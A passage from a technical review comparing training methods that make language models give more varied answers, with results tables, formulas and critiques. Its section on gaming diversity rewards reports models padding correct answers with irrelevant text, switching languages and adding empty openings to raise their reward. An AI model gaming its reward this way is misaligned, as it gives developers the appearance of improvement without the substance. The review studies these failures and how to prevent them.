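MoDA weights diversity at 100 and quality at 1, so diversity probably determines most of the ranking among answers that pass. MoDA therefore resembles ReDiPO with a floor but no tolerance band.

Users can get several ideas by running the prompt under several labels, or a single answer by leaving the label out. The table compares versions of Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. Embedding diversity is the average distance between answers, and the Vendi score estimates the effective number of different answers. Accuracy is the average score on seven general tests run without labels.

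| Model | Embedding diversity, Infinity-Chat | Vendi score, Infinity-Chat | Embedding diversity, NoveltyBench | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.132 | 1.83 | 0.224 | 62.9% |
| DARLING, original recipe | 0.185 | 2.15 | 0.335 | 62.7% |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 2.86 | 0.380 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.482 | 4.40 | 0.470 | 73.2% |

MoDA's diversity on Infinity-Chat was 76% higher than DivPO's. MoDA was also more diverse on a test of scientific hypotheses (0.547 against 0.198), but DivPO was more diverse on the task of proposing a future research paper (0.233 against 0.176). On both scientific tasks, MoDA's quality score was lower than the starting model's.

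The 10-point rise in accuracy is weak evidence of better general ability. Almost all of it comes from three multiple-choice tests, including TruthfulQA, where the starting model scored 22.2% with reasoning off but 64.9% with it on. Scores on school mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following changed by about two points or less.

In one printed example, MoDA produced 40 different shades in 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", compared with 18 from the starting model. In another, which asked for a well-received book that often appears on top book lists, the starting model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. MoDA named six different books, but four were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. The similar titles suggest a narrow search, and some of the books are doubtful answers to the question.

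### Training without the floor

*Forty Shades of Blue* also reports results from adding the two rewards together without the floor. The last two columns give average accuracy on the seven general tests.

| Training | Embedding diversity | Accuracy without labels | Accuracy with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, labels only | 0.145 | 62.9% | 56.6% |
| Quality alone | 0.131 | 63.2% | 61.8% |
| Diversity alone | 0.993 | 61.1% | 10.7% |
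| Sum, diversity weight 1 | 0.204 | 67.4% | 68.0% |
| Sum, diversity weight 10 | 0.976 | 64.5% | 5.7% |
| Sum, diversity weight 100 | 0.970 | 61.6% | 5.4% |
| MoDA | 0.257 | 73.2% | 71.6% |

At a weight of 10, accuracy with labels fell to 5.7%. One of the seven tests consists of yes-or-no questions, on which guessing would score about 50%, so most of this model's outputs can't have been usable answers. MoDA gave diversity ten times that weight and maintained an accuracy of 71.6%. This is the most direct evidence that a floor prevents a diversity reward from destroying quality.

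An embedding diversity near 1 is a warning sign, because real answers to the same question share a subject. With the reasoning mode on, MoDA's embedding diversity on Infinity-Chat rose from 0.136 to 0.909, and its quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

The table also shows that, without labels, even the models that collapsed scored about as well as the starting model, so the damage stayed mostly within the labelled mode. The labels themselves added little diversity. A model trained with the same label for every answer reached a diversity of 0.239, close to the 0.257 for six labels.

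The table lists a diversity of 0.257 for MoDA, while the main results list 0.482. The ablation models were trained for two passes through the data and the main model for four, which may explain the difference. But the accuracy without labels is 73.2% in both places, so it is unclear whether all the figures in the MoDA row describe the same model.

### A threshold for short stories

An embedding distance combines every kind of difference into one number. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) instead rewards differences that a reader could name. Its method, DivLM, uses a language model to label each story's genre, style and tone. A story gets a higher reward when the ten stories in its group are spread evenly over these categories and when its characters and places don't appear in the other stories.

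The quality score is the share of three yes-or-no checks that a story passes: whether it follows the prompt, whether it is complete and whether it is free of comments about the writing task. A story that passes at least two checks also receives its diversity score. A story that passes only one receives 0.33, however original it is, and a malformed story receives −1. Diversity can make up for one failed check, so a varied story that passes two (0.67 + 0.80 = 1.47) can score higher than a more ordinary one that passes all three (1 + 0.30 = 1.30).

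Before this stage, the researchers trained the original text-prediction model on creative writing and added back 60% of the difference in weights between it and the instruct model. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on 100 prompts, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Model | Quality checks | Complete stories | Diversity reward | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 0.922 | 0.726 | 0.378 | 0.125 |
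| After creative-writing training | 0.742 | 0.111 | 0.570 | 0.174 |
| DQO | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.380 | 0.135 |
| DivLM, rewarding embedding distance | 0.959 | 0.850 | 0.486 | 0.230 |
| DivLM | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.705 | 0.226 |

DivLM was trained on the diversity reward in the fourth column, so a high score there is expected and the human ratings are more informative. Three people rated sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts. They gave DivLM and DQO almost equal marks out of 5 for quality (4.02 and 4.01), but rated DivLM higher for diversity (3.87 and 2.82). A version of DPO that weights its loss by diversity scored 2.95 for diversity but 1.79 for quality.

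When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos rewarded embedding distance instead, the stories were about as far apart in the embedding space as DivLM's, but they had much less of the variety in tone and style that the two researchers cared about. The score for style fell below the instruct model's.

The model also has to be able to reach the threshold. When the researchers added back 40% or less of the instruct model's weights, the model either never reached the threshold or could not stay above it, so it never had sustained training for diversity. They tried thresholds of two and three passes but never trained without one, so the study does not measure how much the threshold contributed.

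### How models game a diversity reward

Rewards that count words are the easiest to game. When Li and colleagues rewarded four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer, the model often switched to another language or added remarks about how hard the mathematics problem was. Both tricks create new word sequences without a new solution. Accuracy on one attempt was 22.5%, slightly below the 23.4% from training on correctness alone. Rewarding different kinds of solution, as judged by a classifier, raised accuracy to 26.9%.

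Models can also exploit diversity measures based on meaning. In early versions of DQO, a program rewarded correct final answers to mathematics problems. Chen and colleagues found that the model learned to give the correct answer first, then add random or irrelevant text to move its embedding away from those of other responses. Requiring a minimum level of correctness would not have helped, because these answers were correct. The researchers switched to a reward model that scores the whole response, though they note that this limits the method on reasoning tasks, where developers usually use a program to check answers.

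*Forty Shades of Blue* reports gaps in the safeguards when MoDA was applied to another model, GLM-4-9B. The model mixed languages so often that the language penalty had to be raised at least a hundredfold. It also began to open its answers with empty phrases such as "As a model...", because the reward model gave wordy text higher scores. The length penalty starts only at 512 tokens, so short answers could include these openings without being penalised for length. The quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.14 to 2.70. Deleting the openings raised it only to 3.30, so they explain part of the loss.

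A model rewarded for new names could fill a story with them, so in DivLM, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos limit how many names can count towards the reward, based on the number in a typical story from the instruct model. A story without names gets the average name score of the other stories, so the model gains nothing by leaving names out.

Such rules require developers to foresee the trick. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) have a language model read the answers during training and write new penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to score highly. A judge then applies the penalties to every answer. In counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward score, but results on outside tests eventually declined. With the evolving penalties, training could run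 longer and those results improved. The method targets gaming of the quality reward, but it could also be tried on a diversity reward.

Quality can also fall in less obvious ways. Albalak and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with a reward equal to the product of gated quality and average embedding distance. The number of distinct answers out of 64 rose from 18.1 to 37.1, but quality fell from 90.5 to 87.5 and the answers became terse. When the reward also favoured answers unlike the starting model's, quality fell to 77.3. Increasing the group from 8 answers to 64 lowered quality further, to 69.1, and reduced the number of distinct answers from 33.4 to 24.5.

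One proposal is to leave the answering model unchanged and train a second model to write a short hint for each answer. For a prompt about a time traveller's first impression, one hint was to describe an object that should not exist in that era. The second model is rewarded when its hints lead to good and varied answers. This gave 39.5 distinct answers with a quality of 88.2, slightly better on both measures than training the answering model directly. The method requires an extra generation step for every answer.

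## Can the objective be changed so that good answers become equally likely?

All the diversity methods so far need a way to measure how different two answers are. Several researchers argue that a better training objective would make such a measure unnecessary. If collapse is the optimal solution to the current objective, developers can change the objective so that its optimal solution makes good answers equally likely.

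### A reward that cancels the starting odds

GX-Chen and colleagues start from the ratio formula. Setting the ratio between two answers' probabilities to one and taking logarithms gives the condition for them to end up equally likely:

$$r(y_2)-r(y_1) = \beta\,\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)\big)$$

The rarer answer needs a lead in reward that exactly offsets its lower starting probability. No single $\beta$ achieves this for every pair, so GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards instead. Their method, MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), sets a threshold $\tau$ for good answers. Among the answers that reach it, the one with the highest reference probability becomes the anchor, $z$. The adjusted reward is

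$$\bar r(y) = \begin{cases} r(y) & \text{if } r(y) < \tau\\ r(z) + \beta\,\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big) & \text{if } r(y) \ge \tau\end{cases}$$

The earlier example had two good answers with reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, a reward of 1 each and $\beta = 0.1$. The common answer is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. The rare one now gets $1 + 0.1\log 6$, or 1.18. In the ideal solution, each answer's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\bar r/\beta}$, which is $0.6\,e^{10}$ for the common answer and $0.1 \times 6\,e^{10}$ for the rare one. These are equal, so each answer ends up at about 50%, instead of 86% and 14%.

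For answers above the threshold, the original reward $r(y)$ no longer appears in the formula, so an answer that barely passes becomes as likely as the best one. The threshold creates a tolerance band inside the objective, from $\tau$ to the highest reward. MARA needs only the reference probabilities that the KL penalty already uses, not an embedding model or classifier.

### Testing MARA on numbers and chat

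In the simplest test, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to choose 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both numbers equally if the format was correct. They trained it with several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds. With the ordinary objective, all but one of the successful runs gave only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. With MARA, many runs learned the format and still produced both numbers almost equally often.

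This test also suggests that the objective is not the only cause of collapse. When rewards are equal, the ideal solution keeps the starting model's odds, so it should not eliminate a number that model gave reasonably often. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point to random sampling as another cause. In a small simulation, the correct answers started out equally likely, but ordinary GRPO amplified whichever one happened to come up more often until it dominated.

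*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that sampling noise can reduce variety even when it favours no answer on average. Suppose a random update moves a 50/50 split to 60/40 or 40/60 with equal chance. The average is still 50/50, but both possible results are less varied than before. Changing the objective gives training a better target, but noise can still pull the model away from it.

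The second language-model test used open-ended requests. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts from WildChat and drew ten answers to each NoveltyBench prompt. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, a similar method that measures each answer against the average of the others in its group. A reward model not used in training scored quality.

| Model | Training reward | Separate reward | Word-sequence diversity | Embedding diversity | Distinct answers, out of 10 |
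|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, ordinary KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe the result on their project page as more diversity with no loss in quality. The quality scores support this, but the gain in diversity is modest. The standard error on each count of distinct answers is about 0.25, so ordinary MARA's lead of 0.26 over RLOO could be chance. The forward version's lead is 0.74, about twice the standard error of that difference.

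MARA's derivation does not cover the forward penalty, which is averaged over the reference model's answers instead of the trained model's. With it, the same adjusted rewards in the two-answer example would give the common answer a probability of about 31% and the rare one about 67%. The best result in the table therefore comes from the version with weaker theoretical support, although both versions spread probability across the good answers in the researchers' own simulation.

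MARA also can only adjust the reward of answers that the model writes. This experiment sampled a group of five answers per prompt, so an answer with a probability of 0.1 would be missing from 59% of the groups.

### Splitting the KL penalty

Slocum and colleagues change the penalty and leave the reward alone. The KL divergence does two jobs, which become visible when it is written as

$$\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] = -H(\pi) + H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

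The entropy $H(\pi)$ is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is high when the model gives answers that the reference model finds improbable. Ordinary training gives both terms the same weight, $\beta$. Soft Preference Learning (SPL) gives entropy its own weight, $\alpha$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

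Raising $\alpha$ above $\beta$ reduces the effect of small differences in reward, so at $\alpha = 0.2$ a 60/40 preference produces odds of 7.6 to 1 instead of 58 to 1. It also flattens the starting odds. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, two equally good answers that started at 6 to 1 end at $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.4 to 1. Raising $\beta$ along with $\alpha$ would reduce the effect of reward differences by the same amount but leave the equally good answers at 6 to 1.

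SPL also flattens the odds of bad answers. For the table, we use the same two good answers as before and assume that the remaining 30% of the reference model's probability is split equally among 300 bad answers, each with a reward of 0. All rows use $\beta = 0.1$.

| Ideal solution | Common good answer | Rare good answer | All bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objective | 86% | 14% | under 0.01% |
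| SPL, α = 0.2 | 67% | 27% | 6% |
| SPL, α = 1 | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| MARA | 50% | 50% | under 0.01% |

Each bad answer is still less likely than either good one, but there are so many bad answers that together they have most of the probability at $\alpha = 1$. MARA avoids this by applying its adjustment only above the threshold.

### Does the split beat a higher temperature?

SPL's ideal solution equals the ordinary one raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$ and rescaled. Slocum and colleagues therefore call $\alpha/\beta$ a global temperature. It flattens the probabilities of whole answers without changing their order. Ordinary sampling temperature can change that order because it flattens the choice of each token separately.

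The comparison used Mistral-7B-Instruct trained on HH-RLHF and paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. On all nine pairs, SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO sampled at a higher temperature. On six of them, it also beat all the tested sampling methods that discard unlikely tokens. In one example, a DPO story sampled at a temperature of 1.4 broke down into fragments of code and nonsense words, while the SPL stories at a global temperature of 2 remained readable.

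Quality eventually fell under SPL, but most outputs still made sense at global temperatures up to 11. That is much better than the 97% in the table above, perhaps because real reward gaps are larger or because training stops before reaching the ideal solution.

On mathematics, extra variety helped only with hard problems. Slocum and colleagues sampled up to 128 solutions per problem and counted a problem as solved if any was right. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hard GSM8K problems, SPL solved 10% more than DPO and 4% more than DPO at a higher temperature. They tested 200 problems across all difficulties, so a 4% lead on the hard ones amounts to eight problems at most.

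*Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the same split to agents that write code.

### Maximum entropy with a minimum quality

Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, turn the problem round. Their method, QEMPO, looks for the most varied model whose average reward is at least $R$, the average that ordinary training would reach:

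$$\max_\pi\; H(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)] \ge R, \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\lambda r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the solution favours high rewards, and in theory it should be just large enough to meet the constraint. The solution no longer depends on the reference model, so answers with equal rewards get equal probabilities even if the reference model gave them different ones. A variant, QEMPO-KL, also limits the distance from the reference model.

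The constraint sets a minimum for the average quality of answers, so individual answers can still fall below it. In the preference-pair experiments, Pan and colleagues also set $\lambda$ by hand, so the minimum motivates the loss but training does not enforce it.

The table gives their results after training on UltraFeedback, a public preference data set. Each cell shows average diversity, then the MT-Bench grade. The diversity measure combines variety in vocabulary, meaning and sentence structure.

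| Starting model | Start | Standard training | SPL | QEMPO | QEMPO-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.3 / 5.32 | 41.8 / 5.68 | 43.6 / 5.15 | 43.8 / 5.82 | 44.1 / 5.55 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.3 / 6.00 | 40.4 / 6.30 | 42.7 / 6.29 | 42.9 / 6.54 | 42.5 / 6.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 / 7.78 | 37.0 / 7.90 | 40.8 / 7.82 | 38.7 / 7.92 | 38.3 / 7.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 / 7.67 | 38.0 / 7.80 | 37.2 / 6.71 | 39.2 / 7.84 | 39.7 / 7.31 |

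QEMPO produced more diverse answers than standard training on all four models, with slightly higher grades. The two larger models gained only 1.2 to 1.8 points of diversity, and on Llama-3.1-8B QEMPO did not quite restore diversity to its starting level. SPL produced the most diverse answers of any method on Qwen2.5-7B, with little loss of quality, but on Llama-3.1-8B it did worse than standard training on both diversity and quality.

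The QEMPO-KL loss for preference pairs is the SPL loss with different symbols, so the formulas do not support Pan and colleagues' claim that SPL is unstable because it treats entropy and cross-entropy separately. Their main settings correspond to $\alpha = 0.014$ and $\beta = 0.01$, a global temperature of 1.4. QEMPO is the same loss with $\alpha = 0.004$ and $\beta = 0$. The differences among the SPL, QEMPO-KL and QEMPO columns must therefore come from the chosen weights or from chance.

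QEMPO's low $\alpha$ also makes it very sensitive to small differences in reward. In its ideal solution, a reward 0.01 higher makes an answer 12 times as likely, compared with 2.7 times under standard training at $\beta = 0.01$. At this setting, QEMPO makes answers about equally likely only when their rewards are almost identical.

When Pan and colleagues used their objectives in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, entropy rose too far and the reward fell sharply. If every answer to a problem was wrong, the model could still improve its objective by becoming more random. The original constraint was not enough to prevent this, so they added a kind of quality floor by applying the entropy term only where the answers were correct. This stabilised training, and QEMPO then matched standard training on one attempt and solved more of the hard problems over many attempts.

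Other researchers have found similar problems with entropy bonuses for individual tokens. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a simple bonus made the model's choice of first token almost uniform, so many meaningless tokens became likely. *TRE* (2026) explains why the problem is worse for long answers. If a share $\epsilon$ of the probability goes to invalid tokens at each step, an answer of $T$ tokens avoids them all with probability $(1-\epsilon)^T$. For $\epsilon = 0.1\%$ and $T = 1{,}000$, this probability is about 37%.

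### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues try to correct the feedback that favours whatever the model already samples most. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides the reward for each outcome by that outcome's share of the sampled group.

Suppose a group of ten contains six copies of the common good answer, one rare good answer and three bad ones. Each good answer has a reward of 1. After scaling, each common copy has a reward of 1/0.6, or 1.67, and the rare answer has a reward of 1/0.1, or 10. The rewards for the six common copies also add up to 10, so frequency no longer gives the common answer an advantage.

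In the researchers' simplified model, each outcome's probability settles in proportion to its reward. Two outcomes with equal rewards become equally likely, and an outcome with half the reward of another becomes half as likely. This requires rewards that are never negative and have a meaningful zero, and chat reward models don't produce rewards like that.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions that a program can list. The table shows the share of valid solutions that the trained models found.

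| Puzzle | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 32% | 90% |
| Logical rules for gene interactions | 10% | 61% |

These gains are much larger than those MARA or QEMPO achieved on open-ended text, but here a program checks both whether a solution is valid and whether two solutions are the same.

### Equal wordings are not equal ideas

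The main objection to these methods is that a language model assigns probabilities to strings of text, while users want different ideas. Suppose an answer about boxing has 1,000 acceptable wordings and an answer about judo has 10. If all 1,010 strings are equally likely, the model names boxing 99% of the time. LLaMA-3.1-8B Instruct named it only eight times out of ten, so making the strings equally likely could give the user less variety than before.

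Entropy has the same weakness. If $Y$ is the text of an answer and $C$ is the idea it expresses, then

$$H(Y) = H(C) + H(Y\mid C)$$

The last term is the average variety of wording within an idea. One idea with 1,000 equally likely wordings has an entropy of $\log 1000$, or 6.9, while three equally likely ideas with one wording each have an entropy of only 1.1. An objective that rewards $H(Y)$ can therefore favour paraphrases over new ideas. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) distinguishes ideas from wording and groups answers by meaning when it measures entropy.

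Length adds to the problem because longer answers can be worded in more ways. MARA's adjustment also tends to give longer answers more reward, since each extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer. If one good answer has a log probability of −150 and a longer one has −200, the longer answer gets an extra reward of 5 at $\beta = 0.1$, even if both make the same point.

The experiments show signs of this. In the chat test, ordinary MARA produced more varied word sequences than RLOO, but its embedding diversity was no higher. GX-Chen and colleagues also applied MARA to a model that designs drug molecules. In one task, it found 4% more distinct high-reward molecules than the existing method, but they fell into 59 structurally separate groups, compared with 67 for the existing method. The number of groups differed little in other settings, so MARA did not reliably widen the search.

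One reply is to make outcomes, rather than strings, equally likely. Sinha and colleagues demonstrate this in a small grid where 35 paths lead to outcome A and 7 to outcome B, with equal rewards. Making every path equally likely would give A 83% of the probability. GRPO with an entropy bonus learned to choose A almost every time. Inverse probability scaling, applied to outcomes, kept A and B at similar frequencies, although the model still used only a few of the paths to each.

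Lochab and colleagues take a similar approach in theory by treating each "answer" as a cluster of solutions that share a strategy. Their method adds a penalty for uneven probabilities among correct solutions. On a 2024 mathematics contest with 30 problems, it solved up to three more problems (10 percentage points) within 64 attempts.

This reply works when a program can identify the outcome. Stories need another way to determine whether two texts express the same idea. Without one, almost every story counts as a separate outcome because its text is unique, so each makes up the same share of its group. Inverse probability scaling then multiplies every reward by the same number, and GRPO's standardisation cancels the scaling.

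A developer could group the stories with a classifier, as DARLING does for its diversity reward, but this brings back the diversity measure the new objectives were meant to avoid. Slocum and colleagues suggest, as future work, building measures of meaning into preference learning.

### When mediocre answers pass the threshold

Equal probability is desirable only if the answers are about equally good. In the combat-sports example, a MARA threshold of 7.4 admits four answers, two for boxing and one each for judo and wrestling. Each gets a quarter of the probability, and the average reward is 8.5. Lowering the threshold to 3.0 also admits the rambling answer, which then makes up a fifth of the output, and the average reward falls to 7.4.

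The loss of quality can be larger in practice because mediocre answers usually outnumber excellent ones. If 10 excellent and 90 mediocre answers pass, a model that produces each equally often will give a mediocre answer 90% of the time. Inverse probability scaling reduces this problem only slightly. If each mediocre answer has half the reward of an excellent one, 82% of the model's answers will still be mediocre.

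MARA uses the most probable passing answer as its anchor, even though that answer may be one of the worst that pass. Because MARA computes the adjusted rewards of all passing answers from this anchor, a poor anchor shrinks the gap between their rewards and those of the failing answers.

For chat, GX-Chen and colleagues set the threshold at an upper percentile of each batch's rewards. The threshold rises as the model improves, which may explain why MARA's training reward stayed close to RLOO's. However, some answers pass a percentile threshold even when the whole batch is poor, and some good answers fail it when the whole batch is good. A very high percentile excludes mediocre answers but leaves few to equalise, and small errors in the reward model then determine which answers remain.

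## When does more variety cost helpfulness?

DDPO (diversified DPO) shows the clearest loss of helpfulness among the methods that train on preference pairs. It made stories more varied with little apparent downside, but a model trained with it did far worse than the instruct model on general tests.

### Giving unusual winners more weight

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, keep the usual preference pairs and multiply each pair's DPO loss by a weight:

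$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DDPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta_w\,\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x,y_w,y_l)\big]$$

Here $\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ is the ordinary DPO loss on one pair. The weight $\delta_w$ depends on the winner's average embedding distance from the other answers to the same prompt. For each prompt, the researchers rescale these distances so that the smallest weight is 0 and the average is 1. Suppose four stories have average distances of 0.30, 0.32, 0.38 and 0.60. Subtracting 0.30 and rescaling gives weights of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 3. A pair won by the most unusual story counts 15 times as much as one won by the second most typical story, and a pair won by the most typical story adds nothing to the loss.

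The data came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post story ideas and others reply with stories. Readers' upvotes, not diversity, determined the winner of each pair. But the loss sets no minimum quality for winners, so a mediocre story that beats a worse one can carry a large weight if it is unusual.

Chung and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to imitate the forum's stories, then applied DDPO. They scored the models' stories with a reward model fitted to the upvotes. With DDPO weights based on both meaning and style, the Llama model's stories were nearly as varied in meaning as the human ones, and their reward was close to GPT-4o's.

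In a blind comparison by Chung and colleagues, evaluators judged that the best story was in DDPO's set of four 68% of the time and in GPT-4o's 24% of the time. When DDPO was compared with ordinary DPO, the figures were 50% and 34%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evaluators were five of the paper's authors. They read summaries, so these figures reflect the stories' plots and not their prose.

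The printed examples suggest that some of the variety came from departing from the prompt. In one prompt, someone asks a trembling new king why he is shaking. GPT-4o wrote about a newly promoted manager, two newly crowned kings and a reluctant heir. The DDPO model wrote about a president, a bear prince, a couple sheltering from a storm and a child who meets spirits while diving. Judging by their one-line summaries, the last two have no king, even a metaphorical one.

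Quality also fell when each prompt had at most four stories, probably because more pairs then had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1, or choosing better winning stories, fixed this but lost some of the added diversity.

### DDPO on general tests

Samuel and colleagues compared DDPO with ReDiPO on Qwen3-4B, using 5,500 prompts from the same forum and the same number of training steps. The table also includes the two untrained models for reference, with 95% intervals.

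| Test | Base | Instruct | DDPO | ReDiPO, story prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers, out of 10 | 8.78 ± 0.30 | 2.56 ± 0.39 | 6.83 ± 0.53 | 5.88 ± 0.42 |
| MTBench, 1 to 10 | 5.48 ± 0.48 | 7.45 ± 0.32 | 5.29 ± 0.50 | 7.38 ± 0.34 |
| IFEval | 34.9% ± 4.0 | 81.7% ± 3.2 | 56.6% ± 4.3 | 81.7% ± 3.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.195 ± 0.015 | 0.288 ± 0.024 | 0.198 ± 0.015 | 0.287 ± 0.021 |

DDPO gave about one more distinct answer than ReDiPO, but it scored no better than the base model on MTBench and Arena-Hard. On IFEval, its score fell more than halfway from the instruct model's to the base model's. These losses are far larger than the tests' uncertainty.

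### Diversity pressure or Reddit stories?

DDPO was trained on stories that people had written and ReDiPO on answers that Qwen had written or rewritten, so the comparison does not show that favouring unusual answers caused the damage. ReDiPO used the same prompts as DDPO and lost almost nothing, so the prompts were not the problem.

The starting point may differ too. Samuel and colleagues compare the DDPO model with the instruct model but do not say that they trained it from the instruct model. If they started from the base model, as Chung and colleagues did, the low scores would mostly reflect skills the model never learned.

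The original experiments give some reason to doubt that the weighting was the cause. When Chung and colleagues trained models with DPO and DDPO on the same stories, the models usually received similar rewards. But the experiments tested only creative writing, so the weighting could still have harmed other abilities.

Two other papers add evidence that the source of the text matters. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the trained model's performance depends mainly on the quality of the chosen answers. A model learns little about laying out a table or keeping to three bullet points from a popular Reddit story, even if the story is excellent fiction. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), models trained on their own answers did better than models trained on answers from other, often larger, models. On one data set, the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval were 56.7% and 53.0% respectively.

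That difference is small compared with DDPO's losses, but it may depend on the task. According to *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), training on a model's own answers helps mostly when there is an objectively correct result, as in mathematics, and makes little difference in creative writing. This would explain why a model trained on outside stories could write good fiction but do badly on tests that include mathematics, code and exact instructions.

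Narrow training data can also do great harm without any pressure for diversity. *InstructReplay* (2026) describes three instruct models trained to imitate 9,600 short factual answers. Their scores on four tests that required written answers fell by an average of 35 points, while their scores on a multiple-choice test changed by no more than three. On one of the four, the share of answers that the scoring program could not read rose from 6% to 45%. The models had learned the terse form of the training answers and applied it everywhere. DDPO learns from preference pairs and long stories, so the drop in its scores may differ in size, but it could have the same cause.

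The most likely explanation is therefore that much of the loss comes from the stories. Two more runs would test this, one with ordinary DPO on the same Reddit pairs and one with DDPO's weighting on ReDiPO's pairs.

### ReDiPO's scores on its main data

ReDiPO's main experiments used general open-ended prompts instead of story ideas. The table shows how ReDiPO and the other methods performed on the three helpfulness tests.

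| Model | Training | MTBench | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Instruct | 7.45 ± 0.32 | 81.7% ± 3.2 | 0.288 ± 0.024 |
| | DPO | 7.11 ± 0.36 | 81.3% ± 3.3 | 0.282 ± 0.020 |
| | DivPO | 7.28 ± 0.35 | 83.2% ± 3.2 | 0.282 ± 0.020 |
| | ReDiPO | 7.04 ± 0.35 | 81.2% ± 3.1 | 0.285 ± 0.021 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Instruct | 6.92 ± 0.36 | 82.3% ± 3.3 | 0.140 ± 0.016 |
| | DPO | 6.70 ± 0.37 | 81.9% ± 3.4 | 0.140 ± 0.015 |
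| | DivPO | 7.06 ± 0.33 | 82.8% ± 3.1 | 0.128 ± 0.016 |
| | ReDiPO | 6.96 ± 0.35 | 84.3% ± 3.0 | 0.140 ± 0.015 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Instruct | 6.48 ± 0.37 | 74.3% ± 3.7 | 0.193 ± 0.017 |
| | DPO | 6.46 ± 0.36 | 64.5% ± 4.1 | 0.183 ± 0.014 |
| | DivPO | 6.08 ± 0.42 | 60.4% ± 4.1 | 0.181 ± 0.013 |
| | ReDiPO | 6.59 ± 0.34 | 68.4% ± 4.1 | 0.186 ± 0.014 |

ReDiPO noticeably lowered two scores. On Qwen, its MTBench score fell by 0.41, which is large enough to matter but could still be chance. On LLaMA, its IFEval score fell by 5.9 percentage points, meaning the model broke an instruction on about 30 more prompts. That drop is slightly larger than sampling error alone would usually produce. Arena-Hard scores stayed within 0.7 percentage points of the instruct model's on all three models.

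Ordinary DPO had similar or larger losses in both places, although it added no variety. Its MTBench score fell by 0.34 on Qwen, and its IFEval score fell by 9.8 points on LLaMA. Averaged over the three models, ReDiPO lost 0.08 on MTBench and 1.5 points on IFEval, compared with 0.19 and 3.5 for DPO and 0.14 and 4.0 for DivPO. Further preference training on these prompts seems to lower scores even without diversity labels, and ReDiPO's labels added no measurable loss.

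On OLMo, ReDiPO shortened the average answer from 342 words to 248 while the MTBench grade stayed level, so longer answers do not explain the steady grade.

The helpfulness tests could miss a loss of quality. On IFEval and Arena-Hard the models gave only their most likely answer, and on MTBench the researchers allowed substantial randomness only for writing and role-play. The diversity test used much more random sampling. ReDiPO makes less common answers more frequent, so any loss of quality should appear mainly in those answers, which were seldom sampled in the helpfulness tests. NoveltyBench's combined score for quality and variety would help to detect such a loss, but Samuel and colleagues report only the benchmark's count of distinct answers.

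### What the quality filter and the band protect

The OLMo runs in which the researchers removed one step at a time should show which steps preserve helpfulness.

| Version | MTBench | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 6.919 | 82.3% | 0.140 |
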